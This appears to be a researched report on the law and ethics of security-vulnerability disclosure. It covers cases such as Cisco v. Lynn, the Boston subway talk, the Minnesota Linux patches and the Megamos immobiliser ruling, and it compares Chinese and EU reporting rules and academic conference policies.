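Michael Lynn, who worked for the security company Internet Security Systems (ISS), had found a way to run his own code remotely on Cisco's routers, which direct much of the internet's traffic. Many specialists thought the routers had safeguards against this. The flaw he used was already known. eWeek's *Lessons to Learn from Cisco vs. Lynn* reports that Cisco said it had fixed the flaw in releases since April. Lynn's lawyer, Granick (2005), explains in *An Insider's View of 'Ciscogate'* that Lynn thought Cisco had done far too little to persuade customers to upgrade.

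Internet Security Systems (ISS) had approved its employee Michael Lynn's talk on exploiting flaws in Cisco routers for the July 2005 Black Hat conference, but withdrew it under pressure from Cisco, whose representatives tore the slides out of the printed proceedings. Lynn resigned on the day of the talk and gave it anyway. By that evening, Cisco and ISS had sued him and the conference for copyright infringement and misappropriation of trade secrets, and had accused Lynn of breaking his non-disclosure agreement with ISS.

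The trade-secret claim was the most ambitious. As Felten explained it in Princeton CITP's *Cisco Claims Its Product is a Trade Secret*, Cisco claimed that the machine code inside its routers was a secret, that ISS had accepted a licence that prohibited disassembling it, that somebody had disassembled it anyway, and that Lynn had used the result knowing how it was obtained. Felten found it hard to see how the code could be secret when Cisco sold it to almost anyone. He also noted that the complaint effectively accused ISS, one of the companies suing, of taking the secret. Granick planned to argue that breaking the licence was not an improper means of getting the code, because a promise not to reverse-engineer is different from a promise to keep a secret. She doubted that any court would protect a product's defect as a trade secret, and compared it to a car maker keeping secret that its cars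 explode when hit from behind.

No judge considered these arguments, because the parties settled within a day. Lynn agreed to a permanent injunction. He had to hand over his materials and stop circulating the presentation, and he could not do further research with the Cisco code he had, according to The Register's *Settlement reached in Cisco flaw dispute* (2005). He could keep studying Cisco's products by lawful means. Granick thought the companies' case was weak, but told The Register that Cisco had "a gazillion dollars" and her client was unemployed.

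The injunction bound only Lynn and Black Hat, and photographs of Lynn's slides were soon online (Schneier, 2005, *More Lynn/Cisco Information*). Cisco's *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction* (2005) called Lynn's disclosure irresponsible and promised customers a security advisory within a day to clear up the confusion he had caused, so the talk did lead to a warning for customers. Moss, who ran Black Hat, claimed in *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward* (2005) that owners had patched thousands of routers since the talk and would not have done so without it, but he didn't explain how he knew.

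### The Boston subway, 2008

Three MIT students, Zackary Anderson, Russell Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, planned to explain at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2008 how anyone with a magnetic card writer could ride Boston's subway for free. On 9 August, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority persuaded the judge on weekend duty to issue a temporary restraining order. According to the Digital Media Law Project, the order forbade the students to provide any "program, information, software code, or command" that would materially help someone attack the fare system. The judge thought that the talk would count as a "transmission" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and that harm to fare collection would count as "damage".

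The students' lawyers replied in *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson et al* that the Act covers breaking into computers and spreading viruses, and does not regulate pure speech. Judge George O'Toole lifted the order on 19 August. The authority had argued that the Act covered "verbal transmission" at conferences, but he found that it was unlikely to win under the Act, according to InternetNews' *Boston Transit hacking trio free to talk* (2008).

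The authority had also wanted the students silenced for another five months, roughly the time it said it needed to fix the flaws, according to BetaNews' *Gag order against 'subway hackers' lifted* (2008). A vendor's private request that a finder wait five months would not have been unusual at the time. Two years later, the Zero Day Initiative's first deadline gave vendors six months.

DEF CON was over by the time O'Toole ruled, so the order had prevented the talk despite its poor legal basis. But the authority had filed enough detail in open court for others to repeat the attack, according to The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper. A vendor that sues has to tell the court what it wants kept secret, and can easily publish the flaw in doing so. European companies also went to court over research papers on the Mifare and Megamos chips, whose flaws were much harder to patch.

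### How many finders stay silent?

Cases like these don't show how many researchers decided not to publish before anyone sued. A few came forward during Felten's lawsuit, and EFF's *Felten v RIAA* lists their statements. Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, declared that he had found severe flaws in HDCP, Intel's system for protecting video on its way to a screen. He would not publish them because he sometimes travelled to the United States and feared arrest or a lawsuit under the DMCA. He was supporting one side of a lawsuit, but he also gave up credit for his discovery, which suggests that his fear was real.

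The best-known survey is *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, which a group convened by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency published in 2016. In it, 60% of researchers gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor on disclosure, though 92% said they generally practised some form of coordinated disclosure. The 60% figure measures how many researchers worry about legal action, not how many have received threats or kept quiet. HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes and sells reporting channels to companies, reported in 2018 that nearly one in four of the hackers it surveyed had not reported a flaw because the company had no channel for reports. That figure does not measure fear of lawsuits.

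A researcher who reports a flaw privately also faces more legal risk than one who posts an exploit anonymously, because the vendor learns her name and has several weeks to call a lawyer. After the Lynn case, Marc Maiffret of eEye told The Register that people would no longer care to report flaws to Cisco, and Moss expected threats to push researchers towards anonymous posts. A vendor that threatens researchers therefore gives them less reason to report flaws to it first.

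### Protections for finders

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt some activities from the DMCA's ban on bypassing digital locks. An exemption for good-faith security research dates from 2015 and at first covered mainly consumer devices, cars and some medical devices. The Librarian dropped the limits on the kind of device in 2018, and in 2021 removed a condition that the research must break no other law. The Librarian renewed the exemption in 2024, but it will lapse if it isn't renewed again. It covers only the act of bypassing a lock. The Librarian can't grant exemptions from the separate ban on distributing bypassing tools, so a researcher who publishes a program that breaks a lock still takes a legal risk. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, sued in 2016 to have the law struck down on free-speech grounds. A federal appeals court rejected his general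 challenge in 2024.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that someone allowed into part of a computer does not commit a crime under the Act by using the information there for a forbidden purpose. The court did not decide whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. Its policy covers people who test for, investigate or correct a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to improve security. It excludes anyone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner.

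The policy does not bind state prosecutors, and a later administration can withdraw it. It also does not prevent private lawsuits. Felten, Lynn and the MIT students faced threats from companies and a transit authority, which the policy would not have stopped.

Vendors can reduce these legal risks with a safe harbour, a published promise not to sue or report anyone who follows the vendor's rules for testing. Since 2020 the US government has required most of its civilian agencies to make such a promise. The promise binds only the organisation that makes it, so if a test of one company's website also reaches its hosting provider or a customer's data, the provider or customer can still take legal action. The rules may also require researchers to keep their findings secret. In 2017 Kevin Finisterre, who had reported exposed data to the drone maker DJI, turned down a $30,000 reward because he objected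 to the company's terms, and said that its lawyers had raised the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Some European countries protect researchers by law. Since 2023 Belgian law has shielded those who have no intent to harm, do no more than necessary to show the flaw, and promptly tell both the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre. They may not publish without the centre's agreement, so they cannot set their own disclosure deadlines. Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. The EU's 2022 NIS2 directive requires every member state to appoint a coordinator for disclosure, but lets each state decide whether to protect researchers from prosecution. In January 2024 a German court fined a programmer €3,000. He had used a password he found in a company's software to look into its database, then reported that customers' data was exposed. A researcher in Belgium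 who tests a server in Germany may need protection in both countries.

### China's rules of 2021

Governments have also begun to regulate disclosure itself. Since 1 September 2021, China has required vendors to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. Finders may not publish before the vendor offers a fix. If they think the public needs to know sooner, they must assess this with the vendor and report to the authorities. The rules also bar them from publishing programs made to exploit flaws and from giving unpublished details to anyone abroad except the vendor.

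If these rules covered Larder, the vendor would have to tell the ministry by 4 March. If the vendor then delayed the patch until its autumn release, the finder could not publish in May to speed it up, because the rules forbid publishing an unfixed flaw even when a disclosure deadline has passed. The government could press the vendor instead, but customers would not know about the flaw in the meantime.

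In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a logging component that many Java programs use. One of the company's engineers had reported the flaw to the component's volunteer maintainers. Alibaba had found the flaw but wasn't the vendor, so the two-day duty didn't obviously apply to it. Other Chinese companies probably concluded that they should tell the ministry about flaws they found in anyone's products.

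Critics worry about how the state uses the reports. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how the ministry's reports can reach bodies that work with China's main intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules probably helped explain why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. These are inferences from institutional links and timing, and they don't show that any particular report led to an attack, though the state would have strong reason to hide such a link.

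The rules also constrain researchers less if they are outside China. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, points out that they can still publish a flaw in a Chinese product without the vendor's cooperation, through an independent organisation that issues vulnerability identifiers.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connects to a network and is on sale in the EU. Most of it applies from December 2027, but its reporting duties have been in force since 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Get Ready*, note that companies had until then mostly shared such information voluntarily. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product now has to send:

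1. an early warning within 24 hours;
2. a fuller report within 72 hours of learning of the attacks, with a first assessment of severity and any temporary mitigations;
3. a final report within 14 days after a patch or workaround becomes available.

The manufacturer files these reports on a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which sends them to the relevant national response team and to ENISA at the same time. The duty covers older products still on sale, as well as flaws in components that someone else wrote, once the manufacturer confirms that they affect its own product. The manufacturer must also report severe security incidents, on a slightly different timetable.

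| | China's rules | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | The vendor learns of a flaw | Reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited a flaw, or a severe incident |
| First report due | Two days | 24 hours |
| Who receives it | The industry ministry | A national response team and ENISA |
| Publication by the finder | Not before a fix, with narrow exceptions | No ban |

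*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) points out that vendors generally don't have to report a newly discovered bug to the authorities. If Larder's finder reported privately on 2 March, the vendor would owe the authorities nothing until it learned of an attack. If she stayed silent and the vendor learned of the attacks on 12 September, it would have to send the early warning by 13 September and the fuller report by 15 September. If a patch came out on 2 October and no workaround was available earlier, the final report would be due by 16 October.

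In that example, officials would know about an unpatched flaw for almost three weeks. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, dozens of security specialists warned that a collection of such reports would attract spies and that governments might use the flaws themselves. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, national teams can now delay passing on a report under conditions the European Commission set in December 2025. The danger is also smaller than under the Chinese rules, because at least one attacker already knows about the flaw by the time the manufacturer reports it.

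The trigger creates a different problem, because a manufacturer that doesn't look for attacks will seldom have reliable evidence of one and so will have less to report. Mayoral-Vilches, whose company develops AI agents for security work, argues that automated attacks have already undermined the trigger. In his view, agents either probe every exposed product all the time or leave too few traces for anyone to identify an attack. The reporting duty is too new for manufacturers' reports to show whether he is right.

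The Act's fines, of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, don't apply until December 2027, when manufacturers must also start operating a policy for coordinated disclosure. The policy will give researchers somewhere to send a report, but it won't stop a manufacturer from suing them over how they found the flaw.

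## What do academic security conferences require before a flaw is published?

Computer-security researchers publish mainly at conferences. The four leading ones are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). Over the past decade, their organisers have begun to address ethical questions that university ethics boards seldom consider.

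### Why ethics boards pass over security research

In the United States, an institutional review board must approve government-funded research on human subjects. Some other countries have similar boards, but many have none. The American rules followed medical scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left men with syphilis untreated, so the boards ask what researchers will do to the people they study. Someone who takes a program apart on her own computer isn't studying anybody, though an attacker who reads her paper could harm thousands of people.

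Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, note that boards may decline to review vulnerability disclosure for this reason, or may know too little about it to judge. If the finder of the Larder flaw asked her university's board when to publish, it would probably reply that her work was outside its remit. ACM CCS's 2026 *Call for Papers* warns authors that a board's approval is "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient" to show they behaved ethically.

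### The Menlo Report

The Menlo Report of 2012 adapted the American principles for medical research to computing. It grew out of arguments among network researchers around 2009 over whether they could infiltrate botnets, networks of hijacked computers, in order to study them. Its four principles apply to a paper about an unpatched flaw like Larder's roughly as follows:

- **Respect for persons** means obtaining informed consent and protecting vulnerable people. The report extends this concern to people whom the research affects indirectly, such as Larder's customers. The finder can't ask thousands of strangers for consent without revealing the flaw, so the best she can do is give them a chance to protect themselves before she publishes.
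- **Beneficence** means weighing the probable harm against the benefits and planning the work to reduce the harm. She would test only her own copy, tell the vendor, and leave out details that readers don't need.
- **Justice** means sharing burdens and benefits fairly. She gains a publication, while the greatest risk falls on small firms that have no full-time administrator and patch slowly.
- **Respect for law and public interest** rules out testing the flaw on a customer's server.

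The principles do not specify what she should do if the vendor stalls. A supporter of full disclosure could argue that beneficence requires her to warn customers, while Rescorla could argue that it requires silence. The report requires her to weigh the two options but has no method for estimating how likely an attack is.

The Menlo Report also took a long time to reach most researchers. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, read 99 calls for papers from the four conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. They found that no call mentioned the report until IEEE S&P's did in 2022, ten years after the report was published. The US Department of Homeland Security has since archived the report without replacing it.

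### The Minnesota patches

In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried to show that an attacker could add vulnerabilities to open-source software by disguising them as small fixes. They tested the idea on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Its maintainers review patches that contributors send by email.

Wu and Lu (2020) describe the experiment in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They looked for places where the kernel needed only one more condition to have a vulnerability and had a minor bug nearby. They wrote three patches, each under five lines, that addressed the minor bug but supplied the missing condition, and sent them from an email account that did not identify the researchers. When a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they pointed out the problem, asked him not to apply the patch and sent a correct one. They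 wrote that none of the faulty patches entered Linux, and apologised for wasting the maintainers' time.

The paper got two "accept" and two "weak accept" scores at IEEE S&P, which put it in the top 5% of submissions. One reviewer briefly raised a possible ethical concern, but the others did not pursue it. After Lu posted the abstract on Twitter in November 2020, several people objected that the maintainers had been unwitting subjects of an experiment. The conference chairs asked Wu and Lu to consult their university's board. The board decided the study was not human-subjects research, and the chairs kept the paper. Wu and Lu defended the work by saying that users of open-source software "have the right to know the potential risks", which is the main argument for full disclosure.

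In April 2021 an unrelated project by the same group revived the dispute. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, asked the community to stop accepting the university's patches and to review those it had already sent, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* reports that the university had submitted nearly 400 patches since 2018. The researchers apologised on 24 April. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), they explained that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". Kroah-Hartman replied that until the university did what the Linux Foundation had asked, "we do not have anything further to discuss", according to Tom's Hardware's *The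 Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. One of the foundation's demands was that the university's board normally ensure that people consent to experiments on them.

Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on 26 April so that they would not benefit from an improper study or set an example for others. They thought they should have asked the community's leaders first. Company managers can approve a simulated break-in without warning their staff, so the need for surprise did not rule out permission. The University of Minnesota lists a statement of 9 May in which the department confirmed the findings of the Linux Foundation's advisory board, whose review found none of the deliberately faulty code in the main version of Linux.

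The conference's investigation (IEEE S&P, 2021) concluded that the study had broken the Menlo Report's principles on autonomy and on balancing risks and benefits. The committee thought an experiment on a simulated project would have taught at least as much with far less potential for harm. It also found that the researchers had not told the ethics board enough about the experiment. When the committee finally examined the patches, it judged the paper's description misleading in places. The maintainers had rejected the three faulty patches for various reasons, not necessarily because of the hidden bugs, and the experiment did not convincingly support the paper's main claims.

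### New committees and a backlash

For its 2022 conference, IEEE S&P created a committee to review any paper that an author or reviewer flagged as ethically doubtful, whether or not a university board had approved the work. It also added a checkbox for flagging papers and expanded the ethics section of its call for papers. USENIX Security set up a committee the same year, and NDSS has one now, while CCS leaves these decisions to the chairs of its subject tracks. The committees usually question the authors and make a recommendation, and the conference chairs decide. Nine of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees linked the changes to the Minnesota paper, though one senior researcher called it only "a catalyst".

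A checkbox would probably have sent the Minnesota paper to the committee, since one reviewer had noticed the problem. But by then Wu and Lu had already sent their patches. A late review is more useful for a paper about an unpatched flaw, because most of the harm would come from publication.

USENIX Security went further in 2025 by requiring every paper to discuss ethics. Hantke and colleagues say that this surprised many authors and led to the rejection of over 20% of papers in the first cycle, mainly for missing ethics sections. One former chair told them that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". Two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains that the conference's 2026 rules required an analysis of everyone the research could affect. Authors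 also had to attest that their plans for after publication were ethical. For 2027, USENIX Security has made the ethics appendix optional again but strongly encourages it.

### What the four calls require

The table compares the 2027 calls for USENIX Security (a preliminary version), IEEE S&P and NDSS with the 2026 call for CCS.

| | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | NDSS | ACM CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
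| Ethics statement | Strongly encouraged | Required, but may say "None" | Optional | Required if the paper raises concerns, for example by analysing real-world vulnerabilities |
| Telling the vendor | No specific rule | By the rebuttal deadline | Report, or at least a plan, for high-impact flaws | Authors describe how they limited harm, for example by disclosure |
| Embargo on an accepted paper | On request, until the symposium | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure |
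| Code and data | Required, or reasons for withholding them | Strongly encouraged | Strongly encouraged | Required, or reasons for withholding them |

Only IEEE S&P sets a deadline for telling the vendor. Authors must do so "no later than the rebuttal deadline", the date by which they answer the reviewers' questions, and the chairs allow longer only in exceptional cases. Reviewers may treat a failure to disclose as grounds for rejection. NDSS asks authors who report a potentially high-impact flaw to "report or at least discuss their plan for responsible disclosure". USENIX Security has no such rule, but it can reject any paper on ethical grounds, so an author who never told the vendor would risk rejection. In their calls for papers, none of the four conferences asks for a copy of the report to the vendor or the vendor's answer, so reviewers depend on the authors' account.

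None of the conferences requires a patch before publication. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) recommends a stricter standard, under which authors tell the vendor early enough for it to fix the flaw before the paper appears, or explain why they did not. Some of Hantke's interviewees wanted exceptions, because certain vendors had broken embargoes and hardware makers need far longer than software companies to fix flaws.

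In practice, the length of the review gives vendors time to fix flaws before publication. For the first cycle of USENIX Security 2027, authors submitted papers by 25 August 2026 and must deliver final versions by 14 January 2027, after which the conference publishes them. A vendor told of a flaw on the submission date would have 142 days before the January deadline, well over the 90 that Project Zero allows, while one told only when the rebuttal period opened on 5 November would have 70. If authors request an embargo, the conference holds the paper until 11 August 2027, which gives a vendor told at submission 351 days. Papers from the second cycle come out on that day anyway, so an embargo would not delay them.

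The calls for papers offer authors no help if a vendor threatens them, as the music industry threatened Felten, or gets a court order delaying publication, as happened with the Megamos paper.

### How many papers disclose, and how vendors answer

Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers that the four conferences published in 2024. They found that 257 of them (22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, and most of these still used the word "responsible". Only 36 papers mentioned the Menlo Report by name, and 839 did not discuss ethics.

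The 22% doesn't measure compliance, because many of the other papers proved theorems, proposed designs or tested ways of finding flaws, and so had nothing to report to a vendor. Measuring compliance would require counting the papers that found a flaw in a real product and checking whether the researchers told the vendor in each case. Sri Ramulu and colleagues did not do this or count vendors' replies.

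*The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) studied online services that leaked users' data through links in text messages. Only five of the vulnerable services had a section on their security policy, and only two of those had a page for reporting bugs. Another offered an encryption key for reports, but the key had expired nearly three years earlier. The researchers found that reporting took a lot of work and was unlikely to bring an acknowledgment or a fix.

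*Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) found a channel for reporting flaws at 20 of 40 companies in Germany's main share index in 2023 and at 37 in January 2025. The researchers thought their study might have prompted some of the increase. A company that publishes an address may still not answer messages.

### Sharing code and withholding exploits

Conferences want authors to share their artifacts, meaning the code, data and other material behind a paper, so that others can check the results. The Minnesota paper is a good example of why, because its reviewers accepted claims that did not hold up when the patches were examined closely. But if a paper's main result is that an attack works, the artifact others need to check it is the exploit.

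USENIX Security introduced its open-science policy in 2025. Its *Ethics and open science policy* warned that failing to share artifacts publicly and permanently would lead to immediate rejection, even after conditional acceptance. The 2027 call requires release for acceptance only when authors can make the artifacts public, and lists "adversarial risk" among the reasons for keeping one private. It still asks authors to show private artifacts to the reviewers if they can. CCS accepts "responsible disclosure concerns" as a reason for withholding an artifact and suggests sharing a partial or redacted version.

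Showing the exploit only to reviewers resolves much of the conflict, since they can check the claim without attackers getting the code. But other researchers, who might find a mistake, can't repeat the test. Reviewers also usually access the artifact through an anonymous web link, so an exploit for an unpatched flaw may have little protection except that few people know the address.

CCS reviewers may reject a paper that withholds more than this if they find the reasons unconvincing and can't evaluate its main contribution without the artifact, so an author who is unsure may release too much. Neither conference specifies how dangerous an exploit must be before authors should keep it private, or how soon they should release it once a patch is out. Litchfield's experience with Slammer suggests that six months can be too short. If the vendor can never patch the product, waiting doesn't help,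 and the authors have to decide whether to release the exploit at all.

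## What should be published when a flaw cannot be patched?

A finder who gives a vendor 90 days assumes that the vendor can write a patch in that time and that users can then install it. Some flaws, however, are in parts of a system that no software update can change. Their finders still have to decide whom to tell and what to publish, but they can't expect a delay of a few months to remove the danger.

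### Flaws that an update can't remove

There are roughly four reasons why an update may not help, and some products suffer from more than one:

- The mistake is in a chip's circuits, or in code that the factory wrote into it permanently. The first instructions an iPhone runs are of this sort. Apple made them unchangeable on purpose, so that attackers couldn't tamper with them.
- The mistake is in a protocol, the rules by which devices from different companies exchange messages. A company that corrects only its own devices may cut them off from everyone else's.
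- The vendor has stopped supporting the product. A patch may still be possible if someone pays for it. Microsoft ended support for Windows XP in 2014, but released an emergency patch for it in May 2017 as the WannaCry worm spread.
- Somebody has to visit each device or hand out a new one, as with door locks, travel cards and car keys.

When a flaw cannot be patched, the "fix ready" (F) and "fix deployed" (D) events in the six-event model either never happen or happen years late. In the table, a new product without the flaw counts as the fix.

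| Flaw | Vendor aware (V) | Full details or exploit public (X) | Fix ready (F) | Fix deployed (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mifare Classic card | March 2008 | October 2008 | 2008, as a new card | Still incomplete |
| Megamos car immobiliser | November 2012 | August 2015 | By 2015, as a different chip | As cars leave the road |
| BadUSB | By August 2014 | September 2014 | Sticks that accept only signed updates | As people discard old sticks |
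| Spectre and Meltdown | June 2017 | January 2018 | Late 2018, for some variants | As people replace computers |
| checkm8 (iPhone) | Probably 2018 | September 2019 | September 2018, in new phones | As people replace phones |
| Train-brake radio | 2005 | 2018 | In development in 2025 | Due to start in 2026 |

If F and D come last, the best order left is V, P, X, A, F, D, which scores six out of twelve, the same score as the Larder report whose vendor missed the deadline. Once the vendor knows, further waiting can't raise that score. Waiting helps only if somebody uses the time, for example to post guards or to stop selling the flawed version, and neither affects the model's score.

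### A Dutch travel card

By 2008 the Dutch chipmaker NXP had sold at least a billion Mifare Classic cards. People used them to enter offices and military bases and to pay fares in London and in a new Dutch ticketing system. The cards' security depended on keeping the cipher secret, which Kerckhoffs had advised against. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz told a hacker conference in Berlin that they had taken the chip apart layer by layer and reconstructed part of the cipher. They withheld some of it for fear of legal action, according to Garcia and Jacobs (2016) in *The Fall of a Tiny Star*.

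According to Garcia and Jacobs, their group at Radboud University Nijmegen opened a secured door with a cloned card on Friday 7 March 2008. Jacobs called the university's chairman, who informed the government. Two cryptographers from the intelligence service came to check the attack on Saturday, and that weekend the government tightened access to sensitive buildings and warned friendly agencies abroad. NXP heard on Sunday and was unhappy that the government had been told first. Telling the government first made sense because it could change how guards checked the cards, while NXP couldn't change the cards already in people's wallets.

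On 12 March the university announced that it had broken the card, but kept the details for a conference paper in October. NXP wanted the university to wait until 2010 and said it would hold the university and its researchers responsible for any damage. NXP had offered to cooperate under a non-disclosure agreement, which Jacobs refused partly because it could have stopped him from talking to journalists and members of parliament. According to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, the university offered to let an arbitrator decide the publication date, but NXP did not accept. NXP sued in July, and on 18 July a court in Arnhem refused to block the paper.

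NXP's Fred Rausch told reporters it was a shame the article would appear before the company had taken extra security measures, according to DutchNews.nl's *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008). The article came out seven months after NXP learned of the attack. The junior transport minister, who had survived a no-confidence motion over the affair, eventually required the ticketing company to plan a move to a new card and have outside experts approve the plan.

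The old design stayed in use elsewhere. *MIFARE Classic static encrypted nonce and backdoors*, by the security company Quarkslab, describes a compatible chip that a Chinese manufacturer released in 2020 with defences against the known attacks that needed only a card. The chip was gaining market share when Quarkslab broke it and found a backdoor.

### A car key in England

An immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting unless a chip in the key proves that it holds a secret number. Verdult and Garcia (2015), in *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer*, describe three ways to recover that number from a chip used by Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen, Volvo and others:

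- On many keys the memory was unlocked, or locked with a publicly known default code. An attacker could overwrite the secret number piece by piece and work it out within 30 minutes.
- Some carmakers had set the first 32 of the number's 96 bits to zero. With a large table prepared in advance, an attacker could find the rest in minutes.
- The cipher kept only 56 bits of internal state. After recording two exchanges between car and key, an attacker needed about 2⁵⁶ trials instead of 2⁹⁶, or two days on a specialised computer.

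Carmakers could prevent the first two attacks by setting up keys properly, and an owner with the right card reader could lock an unlocked key at home. Preventing the third would take a new cipher, which would require new chips.

In November 2012 the researchers reported the flaw to EM Microelectronic, which made the chip and licensed its cipher from Thales. They planned to publish in August 2013 and heard little back from EM. Volkswagen found out about the paper only on 23 May 2013. According to Computable, it could sue in London because one of the researchers had moved to an English university. It did so, and on 25 June Mr Justice Birss barred the researchers from publishing the cipher.

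Verdult, Garcia and Ege withdrew *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (2013) and published only a hash of it, a number computed from the text that would later let them prove what they had written. Verdult gave a conference talk that August but couldn't discuss the technical core. The paper appeared in August 2015, 33 months after EM received the report. Volkswagen agreed to publication once the researchers had removed a single sentence about one component of the chip's calculations, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015). Verdult and Garcia did not release their attack tools.

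### Why the two courts disagreed

Both judges ruled before a full trial and considered the right to free expression in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* describes the Dutch reasoning, and motorlaw's *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013) describes the English reasoning.

| | Arnhem, 2008 | London, 2013 |
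|---|---|---|
| Test for a ban | A pressing social need, convincingly shown | The claimant will probably win at trial, and the public interest favours a ban |
| Danger from publication | Not convincingly shown in the short term | The theft of millions of cars |
| Cause of the damage | NXP made and sold a flawed chip | Publication of the cipher |
| Source of the cipher | Experiments on cards and readers | Software of "murky" origin |
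| Researchers' conduct | Due care | "Self-justification" |

Most of the legal difference came from how the researchers obtained the cipher. Verdult's team extracted it from Tango Programmer, a €1,000 Bulgarian program for making car keys. Birss assumed that people may take apart a product they have bought. But he thought the program's makers had probably obtained the cipher improperly, and that the researchers should have realised this, so publishing it would be a breach of confidence. A laboratory could have extracted the cipher from the chip for about €50,000. If the researchers had paid for that, Volkswagen would have had a much weaker claim, although thieves would have learned the same thing from the paper.

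The judges also answered different questions about harm. According to Computable's *Krakers ov-chipkaart mogen publiceren* (2008), the Dutch judge said NXP was responsible for its own damage because it had made and sold a defective chip. That assigns blame but doesn't help a cardholder who suffers a break-in. Birss asked whether an order could prevent thefts, then relied on the claimants to fix the weakness, which they couldn't do for cars already on the road.

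Birss may have been right that the risk was greater. Car thieves make money, whereas the Dutch research institute TNO saw no criminal business case in ticket fraud, a judgement Garcia and Jacobs later accepted. An attacker also needs the cipher to carry out the two less demanding attacks. But the police already suspected thieves of using "diagnostic" devices to start cars without a key, and anyone with €1,000 could buy a program that contained the cipher, though extracting it took skill.

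Birss was harshest about the researchers' "mantra of 'responsible disclosure'", since they had refused to delay any further. Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson, in a critique that barnoldlaw (2013) quotes at length, replied that he had misunderstood the term by defining it as telling the manufacturer in advance and leaving out the publication date that researchers fix at the start. They wrote that researchers typically allowed six weeks for software and six months for hardware, and Verdult's team had allowed nine months. The team had followed the custom, but that leaves open what a carmaker can do in six months about cars it has already sold. Volkswagen itself had less than three months' notice, though the judge accepted that this was not the researchers' fault.

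The ban harmed car owners less than its critics implied, because people can be told to lock up their keys without seeing the cipher. It did more harm to other researchers, who couldn't check the claim about the cipher's design. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security professor, objected that criminals would carry on while honest people didn't know about the problem. The Conversation's *Why there must be freedom to publish flaws and security vulnerabilities* similarly argues that the gagging order left the problem unfixed. By 2015, Verdult and Garcia understood that measures were in place against the two less demanding attacks. The cipher's flaw remained, but the published paper still gave the cipher and the authentication protocol "in full", according to its abstract.

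### Memory sticks, processors, phones and trains

A USB stick contains a small controller chip with its own software, and on many sticks a computer can rewrite that software. At the Black Hat conference in August 2014, Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell showed that a rewritten stick could present itself as a keyboard and type commands, an attack they called BadUSB. Nohl said he had warned a Taiwanese manufacturer, which repeatedly denied that the attack was possible. He and Lell withheld their code. Less than two months later, Adam Caudill and Brandon Wilson published their own, arguing that manufacturers would do nothing as long as only well-funded attackers could use the method. No general recall followed, and buyers still can't tell from the outside which sticks are vulnerable. Criminals who later mailed malicious USB devices to American companies used cheap programmable boards, so they didn't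 need the published code.

Spectre and Meltdown arose from a shortcut in nearly all modern processors, which save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in its fast memory. A malicious program can read secrets from those traces by timing its memory accesses. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. Other researchers found both flaws independently before the agreed publication date.

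The embargo broke because Linux developers write their software in public. Outsiders noticed a hurried change to how Linux separated its own memory from that of other programs. On 26 December an AMD engineer explained in a public message why AMD's chips didn't need the change, which strongly hinted at the cause. The Register outlined Meltdown on 2 January, and Google and the other researchers released the details on 3 January, six days early.

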